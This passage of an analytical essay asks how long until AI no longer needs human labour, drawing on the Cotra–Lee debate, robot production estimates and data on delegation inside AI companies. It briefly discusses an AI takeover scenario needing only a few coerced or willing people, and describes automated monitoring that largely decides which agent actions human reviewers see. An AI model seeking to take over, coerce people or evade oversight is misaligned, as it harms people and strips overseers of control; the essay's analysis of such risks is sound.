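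She then expects AI to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production would pass through the same three milestones, mainly as companies installed AI in more places and built more robots for it to operate. Her forecast for mines and chip factories therefore depends on her forecast for research. If automated research produced AI that programmed better but still learned physical work slowly, as Reed's argument suggests, production would reach those milestones later than she forecasts.

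Adequacy in production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. Suppose a million chips are running and 100,000 wear out each year. If machines alone could make 20,000 new chips a year, they would have reached adequacy, but the AI population would shrink. They would have to make 100,000 a year to keep it steady.

### Hands, repairs and the Cotra–Lee debate

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), published by the magazine Asterisk.

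Part of the gap comes from a route that doesn't involve humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but that developing such a different technology could take decades. Cotra's ten-year forecast includes this route, so it isn't about robots alone.

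Their main disagreement about robots is whether the bodies or the brains limit what they can do. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is much easier for robots. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots don't even have the sensors to collect training data on touch. Other sensors might make up for this, as lidar does in self-driving cars, whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

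Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their hands. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful without changing their hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, notes that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed precise tasks with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Hands may therefore delay self-sufficient AI less than his first argument implies.

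His argument about durability is stronger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years ago he saw Starship's delivery robots working well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened. Because the robots needed no major hardware breakthrough, he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins held them back.

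Self-sufficient AI would also need robots that can do the repairs. Suppose each robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's time. The fleet then spends a fifth of its working hours on repairs. If a repair takes 100 hours, the robots do nothing but repair one another. More intelligence might shorten the repairs, but parts such as elbow motors would still wear out.

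Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs, leaving a person to carry parts to a fixed robot or unload a driverless truck. Companies would then have little reason to pay for a humanoid robot to do the rest, because a person who spends a few minutes an hour moving boxes costs a profitable factory very little. The factory would still stop without that person, which makes this an economic version of the weak link.

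### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. They acquired this tacit knowledge by doing the work and may never have written it down.

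Cotra replies that companies could train AI on the work while those people were still doing it, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Training AI alongside the existing staff is the better answer, because it avoids the sudden loss in Lee's example. But chip manufacturers would have to record what their engineers do and let AI learn from it, and TSMC might not want to share its most valuable knowledge with an AI company. Learning by trial and error would be slow, because a wafer takes months to finish. Twenty attempts at three months each would take five years if each attempt depended on the last. AI could shorten this by testing many settings at once, or by using simulations where they are accurate enough.

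Lee also doubts that replacing staff would make existing chip factories run much faster. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and people handle faults. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and attempts to expand US chip production have run short of trained workers. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the main difficulty may be transferring Taiwanese expertise. If so, companies have the strongest incentive to automate the expertise that is hardest to obtain.

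### Mines, cables and the last thousand people

Chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few places, but many other jobs are spread out. Lee's examples are climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, crawling under buildings to connect them, and working at a mine in Chile. Even if robots did 99% of this work, a person would have to be near each mine or cable to do the rest.

Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might be enough, if AI told them what to do and millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions. But he thinks that if people put up with it, AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace them all.

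Lee's examples are good evidence that the work is widely scattered, but he counts jobs across the whole economy. After everyone died, AI wouldn't need farms, hospitals or most of the cables that connect people's homes. Collier, by contrast, argues that chipmaking depends on thousands of parts and materials from suppliers that nobody would think of as part of the AI industry. A company has much less to gain from training a robot to make one obscure valve than from automating TSMC. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could learn thousands of such jobs without a separate project for each. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

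### The industrial explosion

Robots that could do all these jobs could also make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how this might lead, in three stages, to very fast growth in physical production.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It advises them, improves the factory's procedures and coordinates large projects. Forethought guesses that better-performing workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The estimate assumes that AI could bring most workers and firms close to the level of today's best ones, but some firms do better because they have better equipment, which AI can't provide through advice.

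Fully autonomous factories come next. Many kinds of machine would make parts for one another and together produce more of everything, including factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Once these machines approached the limits of how fast large objects can be built, AI would turn to nanotechnology, because smaller machines can copy themselves faster. Among living things, bacteria can double in hours, while rats take about six weeks.

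Forethought estimates by two methods that the number of robots could initially double in about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

One estimate of how quickly factories could reproduce themselves compares the value of their output with the value of their physical capital. If a billion-dollar factory produced a billion dollars' worth of new factories and machines each year, it would reproduce itself in a year. Forethought says that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US government's economic statistics agency, show manufacturing output of $2.67 trillion in 2022 (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026) and fixed assets of $5.46 trillion (CEIC, *United States NIPA 2023*). The error doesn't affect the ratio, which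 implies that US manufacturing would take just over two years to reproduce itself if all its output were new factories and machines.

Forethought then assumes that very capable AI would run the factories two to four times as productively, which cuts the doubling time to between six months and a year. So the one-year figure depends on this guess as well as on the official data. The estimate also assumes that all output goes into making more factories and machines. If people consumed four-fifths of it, doubling would take five times as long. The estimate includes only manufacturers' own assets, although the mines and power stations that supply them would have to grow too.

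The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of a factory over many years. Doubling the number of robots quickly means paying for new factories up front. Suppose the factory cost is normally spread over ten years and makes up a fifth of the robot's price. If that cost had to be recovered within a single doubling, the doubling time would rise from five months to about 13. If the whole price were factory cost, the doubling time would be about two years. Forethought adjusts its estimate to one to two years, then halves it on the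 assumption that AI would replace the human office work now included in the price.

Lee's concern about repairs matters a great deal because a robot that wore out after four months of working day and night would have done $80,000 of work and would never repay its $100,000 cost. The $240,000 a year would also fall if millions of robots competed for the same work. Forethought gives a doubling time of about a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure seems safer, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

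Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make as their numbers rose. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate. Forethought acknowledges that a single input that didn't get cheaper could prevent this speed-up.

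### How many robots there are, and what they do

Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months, according to Denain and Rivière. They warn that fast growth is easier from a tiny base and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and had been doubling only every eight years.

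Shipments of humanoid robots kept growing in 2026. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). These counts depend on how a humanoid is defined. Unitree, the second-largest maker, complains that Agibot's leading total includes robots on wheels.

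Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, in which entertainment accounted for 33.6%, data production and research for 27%, guiding people in public places for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for about 3,900 robots worldwide.

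Another count suggests more practical use. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots in the same period and classed more than 70% as industrial or commercial, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two counts can both be right if "commercial" includes shows and guided tours, since everything in Counterpoint's breakdown except data and research adds up to 73%.

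By the third quarter, growth was coming mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Agibot expected to have about 1,000 robots at one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Some of its wheeled robots were loading machines and assembling parts for electronics and car suppliers. But IT之家 reported that Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept. Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

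About 6,000 of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to data and research. Their recorded movements can help train later robots, so they could matter more than their share of shipments suggests. If Cotra is right that the brains are holding robots back, producing this data is one of the most useful things today's robots can do.

### How fast robot production could grow

If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, manufacturers would still have to build factories and obtain parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6–9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in Western countries. Converting an existing US car factory can take 6–10 months.

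The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million of one important type each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so that would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year if nobody else used any. A robot with complex hands could need three times as many reducers overall. But making reducers does not require the clean rooms and extreme precision of chipmaking, so their supply should be much easier to increase than that of advanced chips.

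If demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable three years later, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They compared this with past emergencies. In the Second World War, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing still took four years.

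These figures allow a rough check on Cotra's ten years. Suppose sufficiently capable robots arrive at the end of 2031, about when her estimates have AI research reaching supremacy. If production then followed the same path, there might be 10 to 20 million robots by early 2036. Each could work day and night, covering three human shifts, so together they could do the work of 30 to 60 million people. That is roughly in line with Cotra's guess that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. But this timeline leaves almost no time for failed designs or breakdowns, and a larger AI population might need more workers.

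Robots building robots could speed up robot production, but Denain and Rivière leave this out of their estimates. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. Even if each robot did only one person's work, replacing all of those workers would take about 1% of a year's output. Final assembly is therefore unlikely to be the step that keeps production dependent on people. Making the reducers, motors and metal, and building the factories, would be harder to automate completely.

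### Chip factories, data centres, power and mines

Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers between machines, and software routes them. People install the machines, find faults and replace parts. Even with Intel's planned AI agents, people would still do most of the specialist repairs in Lee's example, and ASML's engineers would still have to build the machines.

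The gap in automation between operation and construction is much wider for data centres. Software already assigns jobs to computers and moves work away from any that fail, but people still have to replace failed parts, repair cooling systems and connect new machines. Construction requires electricians, pipefitters and many other trades at a site that changes every day, so it is much harder for robots than factory work.

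A power grid runs largely on automatic controls, but crews repair lines after storms and technicians overhaul turbines. AI could choose power sources that need less human work, such as a solar farm, which might run for a long time without anyone present. The farm would still need replacement panels, electronics and cables.

Some large open-pit mines have used driverless trucks for years. This fits Lee's prediction well, because the trucks do the repetitive driving while people maintain them, handle explosives and deal with unexpected ground conditions. Refining the ore into materials pure enough for chips requires another set of factories, each with its own equipment and specialists.

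These stages limit one another even when each is highly automated. An AI chip is useless without memory chips, a building and a power connection, so a shortage of any one of them leaves the others idle. Governments can also delay a data centre by refusing to approve it. Needing permits doesn't count against self-sufficiency, since nobody would be left to refuse them if everyone died, but while people are alive, refusals can slow the deployment that self-sufficiency depends on.

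### Signs that people are becoming less necessary

None of the physical stages can currently run indefinitely without people. They all need people for repairs, construction and the supply of spare parts, and chipmaking also relies on human knowledge that machines may lack.

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots became much cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair, even if they remained clumsy. Cotra would like to see graphs of robot production and of how robot hands are improving. She would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress.

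Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work at TSMC or in a power station. Lee would give such machines less weight, because he expects them to stop at 95–99% automation and sees humanoid robots as the sign that companies are replacing the remaining people. The 2026 shipment figures support Lee so far, since most humanoids aren't doing production work. The figures provide little evidence on Cotra's measure, because a chip factory could automate a great deal without buying humanoids.

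A direct test would measure how long each kind of site can run with nobody there. If a chip factory could keep up its normal output without staff for an hour one year and for a month a few years later, machines would clearly be taking over more than routine work. The test should include breakdowns, with robots having to fetch and fit the spare parts, because a well-stocked factory could otherwise look self-sufficient until its first serious fault.

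Cotra also wants someone to map the whole AI production stack, estimate how many people it needs, and repeat the estimate over time. She points out that a fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would matter long before the number reached zero, because AI that wanted to take over would then need only a small group of people, who might help willingly or be coerced.

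## Has AI's influence grown faster than its capability so far?

Without the head count that Cotra wants, anyone estimating AI's influence has to use figures that companies collect for other reasons, such as revenue, software use and the number of agents they run. These figures have no common unit with capability, so which grew faster depends on the choice of measures.

If revenue is used to measure influence, whether AI's influence has grown faster than its capability depends on how capability gains are measured. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of about 150 on its Capabilities Index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a rise of 11%, but the percentage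 is arbitrary because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the same improvement would be only 1.4%. Since ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points, the 16-point rise could also count as a nearly 12-fold gain, which is close to the growth in revenue.

Measured growth in capability also varies across other tests. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that when Anthropic has its models speed up a small training program, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, an 18-fold gain. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Even a perfect model could improve on that score by only about 6%, so almost any growing company will grow faster than the score from now on.

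### Comparing like with like

A better test is to hold capability fixed, as in the imaginary chip factory, and see whether people still delegate more. They could do so without being reckless. Clark points out that people delegate when they trust both a worker's skill and how it behaves when left alone, and they can learn to trust a model even if it never changes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes close to such a test, though it wasn't designed as one. It charts what the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents would cost an outside customer. The cost was close to nothing in February, about $150 a day in June, and much the same into July, then rose to around $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump came when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, delegation levelled off while the model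 stayed the same and rose when a better one arrived, which suggests that capability was driving influence. This evidence is weak, because it rests on a few flat weeks and a guess. Dollars are also a poor measure of delegation, since a newer model may cost more for the same amount of work.

Another approach is to compare two groups of people who use much the same model. At Anthropic, Claude writes over 80% of the approved code. On public GitHub, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of commits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some of the gap arises because Anthropic's staff can use models before their release, the public figure leaves out rival tools, and a commit isn't a fixed amount of code. Even so, differences in the models probably can't explain an 18-fold gap, and much of it must come from how willing people are to hand work to Claude and how well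 their projects suit it.

Anthropic could also use data it already collects to test the effect of time on delegation. Its January Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, starting with conversations from November 2025. If the company published that measure every month for a single model, on tasks of similar difficulty, outsiders could see whether delegation grows even when capability stays the same.

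### The latest figures

The table compares the main measures. Anthropic's figures for AI-led research and for agents come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its revenue data comes from its October IPO prospectus, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) summarise. The results of the US Census Bureau's survey of firms come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey published its survey the same month in *The state of AI in 2026*.

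| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Top score on Epoch's index | 150 (August 2025) | 166 (September 2026) | Epoch AI, from tests |
| Length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time | 40 minutes (2024) | At least 16 hours (2026) | METR, from tests |
| **Influence inside AI companies** | | | |
| Approved code at Anthropic that AI wrote | Low single digits (early 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
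| AI research at Anthropic that AI "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Agents running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform | – | About 30,000 (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) | OpenAI |
| **Influence in the wider economy** | | | |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.59 billion (all of 2025) | $16.8 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Anthropic's prospectus |
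| Capacity to run AI agents | 1 | 4.6, a year later (November 2026) | Epoch AI, estimate |
| US firms using AI | About 18% | About 22%, eight months later | Census survey |
| Large firms scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey survey |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on profit | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | McKinsey survey |

METR's figure is barely useful for this comparison now. Anthropic notes that Claude Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Before that, *METR Time Horizons* put the figure's growth at about tenfold a year. If models have kept up that pace since the spring, METR's existing tasks can't measure it, and someone who compared the flat figure with rising revenue would wrongly conclude that influence had grown faster than capability.

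Epoch's index can still measure higher capability, but Epoch changed its statistical method in November, so newer scores may not be comparable with September's. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by mid-November, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried them and four other models on real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for an employee.

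Every figure about work inside an AI company comes from that company. Most are counts, such as lines of code or hours of running time. Surveys of how much AI helps are weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who typically reported a threefold gain in speed but a smaller gain in the value of their work. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. In a separate review, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

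Anthropic's revenue is a more reliable figure, but it measures what customers pay for AI rather than what AI directs. It can also grow because Anthropic takes customers from rivals. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold early in 2026. He wanted to see whether it could keep growing about tenfold a year once Anthropic had most of the market, which would mean that total spending on AI had sped up. As early evidence, the prospectus shows that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, equivalent to growth of a little over fourfold a year. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

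The accounts do show that AI now brings in enough money to pay for its own computing. In 2023 Anthropic had revenue of $41 million and, by Epoch AI's estimate, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on them, or about 60% of its revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, which came mostly from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million.

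Epoch's estimate of the capacity to run agents is the best evidence so far that the number of copies can grow without better models. Even if no model had improved that year, companies could have run 4.6 times as many agents. This capacity grew faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold, because Epoch also counts a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, and newer hardware is better at both. The estimate doesn't show how many agents companies actually ran, since it measures only what the hardware could do, and newer models may use more of it for each task.

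### Work and decisions

AI can do most of the work in an office where people still make every important decision. Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale devised by Epoch, from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude was at least collaborating in over 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached the top level, where it must find a problem, work out what to do about it, and build, test and install the solution without human involvement.

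Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this as a risk, along with the lack of any standard method. If the models overrated their own contribution, the figure would be too high, but the trend would still be roughly right if they overrated it equally in February and August.

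At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. In the company's records, agents' success rates rose between January and July, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produce is high-level planning. Agents could still be making many planning decisions, because it takes one sentence to cancel a project and thousands of lines of code to carry one out.

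Machines now make most small decisions. In August Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents. Software checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week, or some 220 a month, go to a person. Engineers also see their agents' work in other ways, so this isn't the only human oversight, but software now largely determines which of the agents' decisions the company's safety reviewers see.

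### Racing ahead inside AI companies

The strongest evidence that AI's influence has grown faster than its capability comes from the companies that make AI. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26% in six months. Epoch finds that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, and no measure of capability has grown nearly as fast. That spending growth can't last long, since a researcher spending $600 a day would pass $2 million a day within a year.

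Some of the delegation is also becoming harder to reverse. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes an Anthropic report in which agents work six hours for every hour worked by employees. Junior staff's share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% more recently. Anthropic has tripled in size in a year and still hires more technical staff than before, so it isn't short of people. But if other firms also hired a smaller share of junior staff, fewer people would learn to do the work without AI.

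A small gain in capability could explain a jump from 1% to 26%, even if managers kept the same standard for delegating tasks. Suppose they hand over a task once AI succeeds at it 95% of the time, and AI succeeds 94% of the time at a quarter of all tasks. A new model that is two percentage points better would move all of those tasks past the threshold, raising delegation by 25 percentage points. Anthropic's figures fit this account as well as they fit one in which managers lowered their standards.

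The results of the research have also grown much less than AI's share of it. In November METR published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Over roughly that period the company's staff tripled and its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it might have doubled its pace with little help from AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says AI is speeding up the research but it's hard to tell by how much. By his summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed a lot of detail before publication to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping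 others go faster.

### Lagging in the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, influence has probably grown more slowly than capability. If adoption keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of US firms won't use AI until about 2031. The Census survey is also a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI, since a firm that uses it to write a few emails counts the same as one that uses it to run its purchasing. Similarly, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, but that threshold is very low for companies of that size, roughly the cost of one office worker.

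McKinsey's two figures fit the view that adoption is slow to change results. Many more large firms are scaling up agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit hasn't grown. Agents may be replacing work that didn't cost much, or competition may be forcing firms to pass the savings on to customers. Because the profit figure counts firms reporting any effect, it also wouldn't rise if firms' gains had grown from small to large.

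Cautious managers don't explain all of this lag. If the best models fall short of an employee at Epoch, whose staff know these models unusually well, an insurance company may be right to wait before adopting them. The lag would then arise partly because models are less useful than their test scores suggest, and their influence would be following their real capability fairly closely.

Some people outside AI companies, such as mathematicians, have adopted AI quickly. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics papers posted online before peer review acknowledged using AI. By August 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may also have become more willing to disclose their use of AI. They can check a proof, work alone or in small groups, and try a new tool without permission, which makes them more like AI researchers than like a utility or a hospital.

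### Tests for an economic singularity

If AI came to run much of production, national statistics ought to show it. Before today's chatbots existed, the economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether improvements in computing and AI would at some point make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. He proposed six tests. If such growth were approaching, firms should be able to replace labour with capital easily, productivity growth should speed up, and capital should take a growing share of income. Capital should also grow faster than output, computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and official statistics should miss more of the gains in productivity.

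The ease of replacing labour matters most, for the same reason that σ mattered to the sceptics. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, describes a simulation in which σ between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though innovation never speeds up. The data didn't match, since four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and productivity growth was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?* sums up Nordhaus's conclusion as "not before 2100".

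The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now applies a version of these tests to US data every month, under the name Takeoff Tracker. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and drops two that are hard to measure and a third that could rise or fall during a takeoff. Its own additions bring the total to 12 indicators. In the June 2026 edition, seven were neutral, three gave mild evidence of a takeoff and two gave strong evidence.

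| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, productivity growth (two measures), real interest rates, energy use, capital's share along supply chains (two measures) |
| Mild evidence | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment, software as a share of software and research assets, electricity generation |
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income, software and research as a share of business assets |

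The lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff, and the two strong readings are less impressive than they sound. For each indicator, the lab simulates what would have happened if the underlying trend had stayed flat at its 2010 level. A reading in the top fifth of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong. Capital's share of income was already rising before 2019, so it can score as strong just by continuing to rise for the same reasons as before. The lab chose this method because it wants a lasting trend to count. Five of the 12 indicators landed in the top fifth, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent.

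One of the neutral indicators bears directly on the AI-complete closed loop. It measures the share of spending on electronics that goes to capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose an assembler sells a circuit board for $1,000. It pays $200 in wages, keeps $100 for its owners and buys $700 of parts, whose makers pay $300 in wages and keep $400. Owners receive $500 in all, so capital's share is 50%. If it reached 100%, nobody in the chain would be earning a wage, and machines would in effect be reproducing themselves. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. A rise wouldn't prove much by itself, since a chip shortage that raised profits could also push the share up.

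The indicators that have moved mostly measure what firms buy and own, while growth and productivity haven't changed much. One would expect this pattern early in a takeoff, when companies build data centres before they get much out of them, but also if much of the investment turned out to be a mistake.

### Data that would decide between the readings

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment inside a large company. The company could give each new model to a random half of its teams and keep the rest on the old one for six months. Suppose both groups start by letting AI make 10% of decisions on its own, and the share rises to 26% with the new models and 15% with the old one. Then 11 of the 16 points gained by the teams with new models came from better AI, and the other five came from habit, competition or growing trust. If the old-model teams also reached 26%, none of the growth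 would have come from better AI.

The company would have to record which decisions took effect without approval, how much was at stake, and how often somebody later reversed them. If delegation rose while reversals stayed rare, the teams were probably learning that they could trust the model, though a low rate of reversals would mean little if nobody was checking. If reversals rose too, the teams were handing over decisions that the model couldn't handle.

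The Census Bureau could ask firms across the wider economy which decisions, if any, AI makes without a person's approval. The biggest gap in the data is in infrastructure. All the detailed figures on delegation come from AI companies and mainly concern code and research. None covers how many decisions AI makes alone in power grids, chip factories or mines. Regulators could ask grid operators for that number now, while most operators still have staff who remember making those decisions themselves.
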